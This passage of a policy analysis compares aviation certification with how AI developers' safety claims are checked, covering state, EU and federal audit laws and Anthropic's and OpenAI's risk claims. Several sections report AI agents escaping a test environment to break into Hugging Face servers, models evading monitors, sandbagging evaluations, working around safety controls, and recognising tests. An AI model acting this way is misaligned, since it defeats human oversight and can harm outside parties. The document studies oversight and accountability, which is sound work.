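Accidents are so rare that even a clean comparison would be slow. Suppose two certification systems each covered 10 million flights a year. In the safer system, one flight in 3 million ends in a fatal crash, and design causes an eighth of those crashes, or one in every 24 million flights. In the other system, design causes twice as many. Together, the two systems would have about 1.25 fatal crashes caused by design each year. Researchers would need nearly 70 such crashes, or more than 50 years of data, to have an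 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical confidence.

Compliance findings far outnumber crashes, so the FAA could get a quicker comparison by counting how often it later has to correct findings made by its own staff and by manufacturers' employees, though a simple count would mislead because the agency tends to keep the riskier findings for itself. Rechecking a random sample of delegated findings would at least show how often an independent reviewer disagreed with the delegate.

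## Who checks AI developers' safety claims

Hardly anyone checks frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, against official rules, so authorities have few findings to sample and recheck. In most countries, a developer can release such a model without an authority's approval. China is a partial exception, because providers must file a security assessment with the internet regulator before offering many AI services to the public.

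AI developers most resemble US carmakers, who certify that their own products comply with safety standards. But NHTSA writes the standards for carmakers, while an AI developer usually writes its own in a frontier AI framework, a published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The developer then runs the tests, interprets the results and publishes them in a system card.

Outside assessors take part mostly by invitation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers give an assessor more access, they usually do so under an individually negotiated contract, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

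### The rules in December 2026

Legislators have begun to impose legal duties on AI developers who assess their own systems. Most of the new laws require developers to disclose their assessments but still let them do the assessments themselves.

| Rule | Main duty | Outside check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | None required | In force since January 2026 |
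| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | None required | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks | The Commission can evaluate models; its code of practice calls for external evaluators | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Report risks and submit to audits | Independent audit every year | Signed on 6 July 2026 |

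California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework for their frontier models and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses third parties and manages the risks of using its models internally. The law itself sets no thresholds.

A company's promise therefore becomes enforceable, but a vague promise carries less legal risk than a precise one. Suppose one developer commits to withholding any model that helps novices make a dangerous pathogen in a specified test, and another commits to "considering expert advice" on the matter. A court could easily find that the first developer had broken its promise, but would struggle to find the same of the second. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a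 justification within 30 days.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless assurance is not exempt. This resembles the standard the SEC applied to Boeing's press release, except that California's rule is not limited to statements that matter to investors.

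The ban covers only false claims about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A false claim that a chatbot is suitable for children would have to be challenged under a different law. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The prospect of a public finding that they misled people about a catastrophe probably deters most developers more than the fine.

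New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow California's approach closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

The EU AI Act comes closest to supervision by an authority. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

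Even so, the Commission does not certify models. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Signatories define which risks they consider acceptable and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, but they can release the model without waiting for a reply. They must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

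Illinois has gone further than the other US states. Its Senate Bill 315 requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July (Northern Public Radio, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Illinois laws passed before June ordinarily take effect on the following 1 January unless they set another date, so developers are unlikely to have completed an audit under it yet. Congress may also override the law before it produces much evidence about whether such audits work.

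### The federal bills

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the *FRONTIER Act*.

Both would create independent verification organisations, licensed private bodies that audit AI developers. These organisations would be the nearest American equivalent of Europe's notified bodies for medical devices.

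| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that need a licensed auditor | Annual revenue above $500 million | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Who licenses | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who hires | The developer | The developer |
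| Frequency | Every six months | At least every six months |
| Access | Unredacted records, staff and systems, with some limits | The same, with narrower limits |
| If the auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk | It tells the attorney general within seven days | It tells the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, who may suspend the model |
| State laws | Blocks laws on model development for three years | Blocks new state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |

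The FRONTIER Act would also require a simpler yearly audit of somewhat smaller developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor would need relevant expertise but no licence, and would check only whether the company had substantially complied with its own framework, so a developer with a vague framework could pass easily. The licensed auditor of a very large developer would have the harder task of judging whether the framework and safeguards were adequate.

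### What would count as adequate

Both texts define adequate safeguards for the licensed auditors as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Aviation regulators do not use such a test. The FAA does not relax its limit on catastrophic failures for an especially useful aircraft.

Suppose an auditor estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a model will contribute to an attack that kills 10,000 people, which is an average of 10 deaths a year. If the developer expects the model's medical uses to save 100 lives a year, then on a simple reading of the test, the model passes. One can reasonably argue for counting benefits, because withholding a useful technology can also lead to deaths. But nobody can measure either number well, and the developer has a strong interest in a high estimate of the benefits. The people at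 risk may also be different from the people who benefit.

The licensing rules could supply some of the missing precision. Applicants would have to submit their benchmarks and methods, and the licensing official would have to find every element of the plan adequate. The FRONTIER Act would give the official 180 days to write the licensing regulations, and give the largest developers a year from the first suitable licence to hire an auditor. If the official took all 180 days, those developers might not need an auditor until about 18 months after the bill became law.

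### Who pays, and what the auditor risks

Under both texts, the developer would choose its auditor. The FRONTIER Act allows developers to pay the auditors who do the simpler yearly check, but payment may not depend on the result. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. For the licensed organisations, the Act leaves most rules on funding and conflicts of interest to the Commerce Department.

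A ban on payment by results would stop the most blatant abuse, but a developer could still hire a more lenient auditor the next year. That possibility was one of the pressures on auditors under the usual arrangement in Gujarat. The Commerce Department could reduce it by assigning auditors or setting long fixed terms. The bill would also require GAO to report each year on whether the auditors are independent and whether there are enough of them.

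Several provisions of the FRONTIER Act would give auditors reasons to report problems. A licensed auditor would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not see a draft and negotiate changes through the regulator. The government would have to revoke the auditor's licence if a model the auditor had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An auditor unsure about a fault would therefore be safer reporting it.

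However, both texts would protect licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This might persuade more firms to enter the market, since few insurers would cover unlimited liability for an AI catastrophe. But it would remove the threat of compensation claims like those TÜV Rheinland faced in France over the PIP implants. The main risk to a careless auditor would be losing its licence if the government discovered the carelessness.

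### What follows a bad finding

Under the draft Great American AI Act, auditors would refer violations to the attorney general, who could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day and a court order to comply. The draft has no emergency procedure for halting a dangerous model.

The FRONTIER Act keeps the same daily penalty for most violations and adds a timetable for repairs. After a bad report, a very large developer would have 14 days to give the auditor its plan. The auditor would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate, and the government would receive the plan and the auditor's assessment within 30 days of the original report. A company at the $5 billion revenue threshold takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum penalty would be more than a fifth of its daily revenue. For a company with ten times that revenue, it would be about 2 per cent, and paying it might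 be cheaper than delaying a release.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days at a time. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer could request a hearing within ten days of a provisional order but could not challenge the order in court until it became final, except on constitutional grounds.

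Congress could instead require a court hearing before any order. That would protect developers from a Commerce Secretary who misused the power, perhaps to punish a company for political reasons. But it would be slower, and the model would keep running while the government assembled its evidence. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit seems the better compromise because the danger is by definition imminent, although a developer could lose six weeks of business before a judge reviewed the case.

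### Progress in Congress

Neither proposal has become law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft's frontier provisions then reappeared in the stand-alone bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, began with five cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

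In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add language on containing AI systems, in response to an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills since the start of summer, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

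If the FRONTIER Act passed in its July form, Illinois would probably be unable to enforce its audit requirement, but federal law would set a stronger one for the largest developers. If Congress passed only the part that overrides state laws, outside audits could disappear before anyone had learned from them. The FRONTIER Act would restrict misleading statements less than California's law does, because it would punish only false claims that a developer knowingly made in its official report on a model.

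### The case for outside auditors

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information cannot solve the problem. Some details must stay confidential because they would help thieves or attackers, and others mean little without expert interpretation. Financial auditors handle this by examining private records and publishing a conclusion. An AI auditor could likewise read unpublished test results, interview staff, and tell the public whether the developer's claims were accurate.

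They also want auditors to examine the whole company. A model can be dangerous before its release if employees use it internally or if someone steals it, and a test of the public product would reveal neither problem. At Texas City, a reviewer who looked only at the refinery's injury rate would have missed the faulty alarm and the earlier vapour releases.

Because audits vary in depth, the paper proposes four assurance levels. At the first, which it describes as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, which it sets as the near-term goal for leading developers, the auditor sees more private material, takes less on trust and assesses risks across the company. An auditor could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is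 feasible yet. A developer that hid evidence, as PIP hid its gel, might therefore deceive an auditor even at the second level.

Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems or certify products, so their employers could gain from a larger market for audits. That is a reason to want evidence that audits reduce harm before governments rely heavily on them, though it does not undermine the contributors' argument about confidential information.

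Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, make a broader case for private checkers in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must buy the services of one regulator, and the regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government checks whether they achieve the required outcomes and withdraws the licences of those that fail. It therefore needs enough expertise to supervise a few regulators, but need not write detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months.

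The scheme would work best where outcomes are frequent and easy to measure. If the required outcome were a low rate of harmful medical answers, the government could test a random sample of each regulator's clients and compare the results within weeks. Catastrophes are too rare to compare this way, so ten private regulators could all have spotless records for years even if one had approved a model that was about to cause a disaster. During that time, developers would be tempted to choose the cheapest or most lenient regulator. The government would then have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was meant to let it do without.

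### Objections to outside auditing

Qualified auditors are scarce. An auditor needs to understand model training, security, company governance and at least one specialised danger, such as biological weapons. Many people with those skills work for the developers. Brundage and colleagues want the field to grow quickly without losing quality, which is difficult. Europe ran short of notified bodies when it tightened its rules for medical devices. Congress could avoid some of that shortage by starting with the few largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act does, and letting auditors subcontract specialised work.

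Recruiting auditors from AI companies would ease the shortage but create new conflicts of interest. An auditor who hopes to return to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving in either direction, though long waits would shrink the pool of experts.

Auditors also depend on access. If a developer decides which records to show and when, an auditor who criticizes it may fear losing access next time. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed auditors a legal right to unredacted records and require them to disclose any material limits they encountered. But a right of access helps only if the auditor knows what to ask for. Boeing gave FAA staff a summary of its MCAS assessment that left out important assumptions, so the staff did not know enough to question those assumptions.

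Models also change faster than aircraft. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because a developer may adjust the model or its safeguards after the audit. They propose stating the conditions under which each conclusion remains valid and reviewing the conclusion after a major change. The bills adopt part of this idea by requiring auditors to notify the government within seven days of determining that an earlier conclusion no longer holds.

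Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. A developer that spends $10 billion over three years could pay $20 million a year for audits and add only 0.6 per cent to its spending. Its safety researchers' time may be scarcer than money, since they would have to answer the auditors' questions while also working on the next model. For a smaller company with one frontier model, the same audit could be a serious burden, which supports setting a high threshold at first.

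### Who may speak to an outside evaluator

An evaluator who reads every document a company provides can still miss something an employee would have mentioned in conversation. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, raised the questions of which employees may talk to evaluators and who decides what they can say.

In July OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped their test environment and used stolen login details to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

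OpenAI later dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By 2 October news reports had linked the dismissals to information the researchers might have shared with an outside safety organisation (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026). A week later OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details about their conduct.

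The researchers dispute this account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside, Chan reported.

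Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR but shared something he was not allowed to. OpenAI could also have enforced a real policy more harshly because the information was embarrassing. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the policy, the material and any instructions from managers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the case as a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators, the issue that matters most for future audits.

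A developer has good reasons to control what leaves the company. Details of a security failure could help another attacker, and a company that cannot trust its staff with confidential material may share less of it with evaluators. But if employees fear being fired over what they say to an evaluator, they will probably send every answer through managers or lawyers. The evaluator would then hear the official view of an incident and might never learn that the company's engineers disagreed.

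Congress dealt with a similar problem in aviation in 2020 by barring large manufacturers from blocking contact between the FAA and their unit members, the employees who act on the FAA's behalf. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, worked only for the company, and METR was an invited non-profit with no powers of its own.

The new AI laws and bills would not clearly protect employees who speak to outside evaluators. California protects certain employees who report a serious danger, if they report it to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The Great American AI Act draft would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and the employer. Neither list includes outside evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors the right to question a developer's personnel, but it has no section protecting employees from retaliation for their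 answers.

Legislators could close this gap by extending the protection to anything an employee tells a licensed auditor in an official assessment. The auditor would already have a duty to keep trade secrets confidential, so the developer would lose little. For voluntary investigations like METR's, the company and the evaluator could agree in advance which staff will answer questions, what they must withhold and who will decide doubtful cases. Whoever decides those cases should not be the manager whose work the evaluator is investigating.

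## How to judge an AI developer's safety claim

Few people outside an AI company can question its engineers, so most have to judge its safety claims from what it publishes. Some of these claims are broad. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a launch announcement from June, describes Fable 5 as a model "made safe for general use". The claim depended mainly on safeguards that pass queries on some topics, such as cybersecurity, to a less capable model.

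Six questions make a claim like this easier to judge:

1. Which harm does it cover? A model that refuses to help build a weapon may still give bad medical advice.
2. In which use? Safeguards on a public chatbot may not apply to the company's own staff.
3. Below what threshold does the company call the risk acceptable?
4. Who set that threshold?
5. What is the evidence?
6. What finding would make the company withdraw the claim?

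A reader can answer all six questions for the fire rule on aircraft seat cushions. The harm is fire, the use is an airliner cabin, and the threshold is a 10 per cent loss of weight. The FAA set the threshold, the evidence is a burner test, and a failed test would invalidate the claim.

### Anthropic's "low" risk of misalignment

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) for the pair concludes that "the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment of our models remains low". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

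The rating covers only the risk that an AI system could irreversibly raise the odds of a global catastrophe when people rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive assets and it can hide its actions from overseers. The rating doesn't cover everyday unreliability or the use of the model to make weapons, which Anthropic assesses separately. In the same card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models.

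The rating applies to Anthropic's models in general, including their use inside the company. It builds on an August assessment that also covered an unreleased model, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The question about use matters even more for biological weapons, where Anthropic relies partly on classifiers, programs that block dangerous exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats for 11 months, until April 2026, which a reader would miss by asking only how well the classifiers worked.

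Anthropic states its conclusion without defining "low" numerically. In a risk update that spring, it rated an earlier model's risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The summary of its June system card described the alignment risk as "low", which Anthropic corrected to "very low" on 25 June (changelog, Anthropic 2026). Readers could have spotted the mismatch by comparing the summary with the detailed section, but they had no figure for judging how much it mattered.

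Anthropic also decides how much risk is acceptable. Under its own policy, Anthropic publishes its reasoning about whether the risks of its models "are justified by their corresponding benefits to the world". The federal bills would have auditors apply a similar test.

The evidence takes the form of an argument, much like a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The September card updates that claim with results from LinuxArena, a test in which a model attempts a hidden task while another model watches for it. Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Claude Mythos Preview, released in the spring.

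Anthropic responds that it has since adopted a stronger monitor. Against the new monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded unnoticed in 22 per cent of attempts with extended reasoning off and 13.9 per cent with it on. Mythos Preview had reached 15 per cent in both settings against the old monitor. The better monitor therefore made up for the model's improvement with extended reasoning on, but not with it off. Oversight looks about as strong as before, or slightly weaker, so "remains low" is fair only if the earlier oversight was stronger than it needed to be.

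This claim has had little outside checking. Before the release, METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident, examined a different risk, whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. METR had also reviewed Anthropic's February conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. After seeing unpublished material, it wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The conclusion may still be true, but METR's finding is a reason not to take the company's ratings on trust.

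In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It believed its arguments probably still supported the lower rating but had become less certain. This willingness to change the rating counts in its favour, because a company interested only in reassurance would have left it alone. However, when Anthropic restated the conclusion in September, it did not name a result that would lead it to raise the rating again. It could have set a limit on how often a model may succeed in LinuxArena undetected by the monitor then in use.

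### OpenAI's claim about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic's models. OpenAI had concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

| Question | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm? | Catastrophe caused by misaligned models | Severe harm, including from cyberattacks |
| In which use? | Anthropic's models, inside and outside the company | Release of Astra with its safeguards |
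| What threshold? | "Low", with no number | "Sufficiently" minimised, with no number |
| Who set it? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What evidence? | A written argument, tests and monitoring of internal use | Simulated tasks, attacks by testers and monitoring |
| What would withdraw it? | No finding named with the conclusion | No finding named with the conclusion |

OpenAI is more precise about what its model can do. It placed Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. An outsider could test that claim. The level also has consequences, much as a severity class does for an aircraft system. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

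The level doesn't determine how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires risks to be "sufficiently minimized", and a group of the company's own leaders recommends which safeguards are enough.

Much of the evidence compares Astra with its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). That is an improvement, but it doesn't show how often Astra misbehaves, because the predecessor's rate is unknown. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor. When testers told the model to evade detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's monitors. Although these tests were designed to provoke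 the behaviour, the results weaken the case for relying on monitoring as a safeguard.

Astra's use changed soon after its release. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works all day will meet situations that don't arise in a short coding task, so a reader should check which tests covered these agents.

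Anthropic rated the risk that remains, while OpenAI judged whether its safeguards were adequate, so it would be a mistake to rank the two companies by these conclusions.

### What 10,000 clean tests can show

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.0003. The developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, the limit after a run with no failures is 3 divided by the number of tests. A single failure in the 10,000 tests would raise the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000.

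A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would be good for some equipment. Khlaaf and West reproduce an engineering scale with four safety integrity levels, on which a protective system reaches the second-highest level if it fails between 1 and 10 times in every 10,000 times it is needed. But if people use a model 10 million times a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 3,000 failures a day.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A developer might write 100 scenarios and produce 100 slightly reworded versions of each. If the model always responds to the versions of a scenario in the same way, the developer has really run only 100 tests, and the limit is about 3 in 100. Tests in English also reveal little about failures in Swahili.

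Aviation's one in a billion can't be directly compared with 3 in 10,000 to show that aircraft are 300,000 times safer. The 3 in 10,000 is a rate per test, and the failure might be anything from a rude answer to help with a weapon. Aviation's figure is a rate per flight hour for one catastrophic failure condition. Engineers estimate it mainly by analysing parts and backups, but there is no accepted way to divide a language model into parts with known failure rates.

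A developer that relied on testing alone would need about 3 billion tests without a failure to support a failure rate of one in a billion. It could run that many with enough computers, but inventing 3 billion different and realistic situations would be much harder.

Frequent updates weaken the evidence further. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after less than ten weeks (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Tests of the old version support a claim about the new one only if someone can show that the relevant behaviour hasn't changed. Even a comprehensive report can become outdated quickly. The August risk report covered events up to 15 July. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long (*Anthropic Risk Report*).

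A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Then only 1,000 of the 10,000 tests show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the limit rises to about 3 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the clean record doesn't show how it will behave in ordinary use. One limitation Anthropic lists in its August report is that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

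Monitoring real work avoids part of this problem. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety controls, or started other agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the internal responses it monitored. In the cases it found, the model was trying to finish the user's task. This figure is more informative than a clean test because it comes from ordinary use, but it includes only what the monitors caught. A rate just below 0.01 per cent would also still mean almost 100 cases per million responses.

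### Scores for developers' frameworks

Developers set their own thresholds, so their frontier AI frameworks should explain what they are. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, checked how well 12 frameworks did this. The team works at SaferAI, which rates AI developers' risk management. It adapted 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company on each criterion from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others reviewed all the scores.

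Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, the Emirati company G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18, xAI and NVIDIA 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The table's last column shows what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment any of the 12 made on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best company | Best commitments combined |
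|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Developers can also remove thresholds they set themselves. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cybersecurity. The final framework, published the next month, omitted the thresholds.

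The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a short framework could score badly, and one that set a precise but dangerously high threshold could score well. SaferAI's own researchers also helped design the benchmark, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Other rankings differ; AI Lab Watch, which considers more than frameworks, gave Meta only 5 per cent. The low scores are good evidence that the commitments are vague, but weaker evidence about how the companies behave.

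Anthropic's score is also out of date because the company replaced the framework in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had found both benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of experience, and said the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It also aims to have independent outsiders review its risk reports.

The company says it needs flexibility because risk assessment has to change as new evidence emerges. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be practical when the technology is so uncertain. But a developer can improve its tests without loosening its threshold. The FAA, for example, has kept the same numerical limits for system failures since 1982 while changing its guidance on how manufacturers should show compliance.

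### Whether "safety" has lost its engineering meaning

Vague thresholds are part of what Khlaaf and West called "safety revisionism" in April 2025, in which AI developers borrow engineering terms and change their meaning. One of their examples is the safety case, which in engineering shows that a system stays within a limit already set. In its framework, Google DeepMind instead used a safety case to help set the target for how well its safeguards should resist attack, so the argument meant to show compliance also helps decide what counts as compliance.

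Khlaaf and West also object to testing a model's general abilities without specifying a use. Aviation authorities certify a particular design against rules for that kind of aircraft, not a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf and West write mainly about military systems, where a misleading safety claim could persuade officials to deploy an unreliable weapon.

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) draws on Nancy Leveson's work to argue that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators and the organisation around them, and never to a model alone. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Anthropic's products support part of his argument. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so the company offers one to everyone and restricts the other to vetted users.

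Developers can reasonably answer the demand for a specific use by pointing out that customers will put a general-purpose model to uses nobody listed in advance, and that an ability to break into computers is dangerous in many of them. OpenAI's framework also looks beyond abilities by requiring the company to estimate whether severe harm could occur in deployment with its safeguards in place. Khlaaf and West's description of models acting against their developers' intentions as speculative is much less convincing now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, but their criticism of self-set thresholds is as strong as before.

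An earlier dispute was about whether safety tests measured safety at all. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. It combined results from 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety test.

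Scores on MT-Bench, which grades conversations against human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with general ability. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, the correlation was 0.62. Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so these two alignment tests were hard to distinguish from ability tests. A developer could have improved its alignment scores just by training a larger model. A high correlation makes a safety score poor evidence of separate work on safety, though the test can still be useful because a more capable model may cause fewer accidents.

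Ren and colleagues recommended that new safety tests report this correlation. By September 2026, developers were publishing some safety results that got worse as models improved. Astra is more capable than its predecessor but harder to monitor, and Mythos 5.1 beat earlier Claude models at hidden tasks. These results clearly aren't general progress presented as safety, but that problem remains wherever a company cites a higher score on a general test as evidence of safety.

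### Normalisation of deviance

A company can also publish honest results and still gradually get used to worse ones. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Diane Vaughan's idea to AI companies. They identify four mechanisms in the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX crashes, and argue that all four are at work in AI companies: pressure to release products, false reassurance from past success, information that doesn't reach the people who decide, and weakening outside oversight. For example, when a model causes no disaster, it becomes harder to argue for stricter tests of the next one.

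The paper, published in September, compares developers' frameworks to "self-certification" at Boeing. If anything, the comparison understates AI developers' freedom, because the FAA wrote the rules that Boeing's signatories applied.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their argument. They chose three famous failures, which can show how drift happens but not how often it ends in disaster. AI companies also discuss their own risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did, and a company may revise its policies because it has learned something. The paper suggests treating a change as a sign of learning if it follows new safety information, and as a sign of drift if it follows competitors' releases.

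Anthropic's decision to raise its risk rating after the cybersecurity incidents looks like learning. xAI's removal of thresholds that its model had just exceeded looks more like drift, although the company may have had technical reasons. Two cases are far too few to draw conclusions about the industry. Researchers could apply the test to every published revision, but Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why, so their reasons are hard to establish.

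### Where the aviation comparison holds and where it fails

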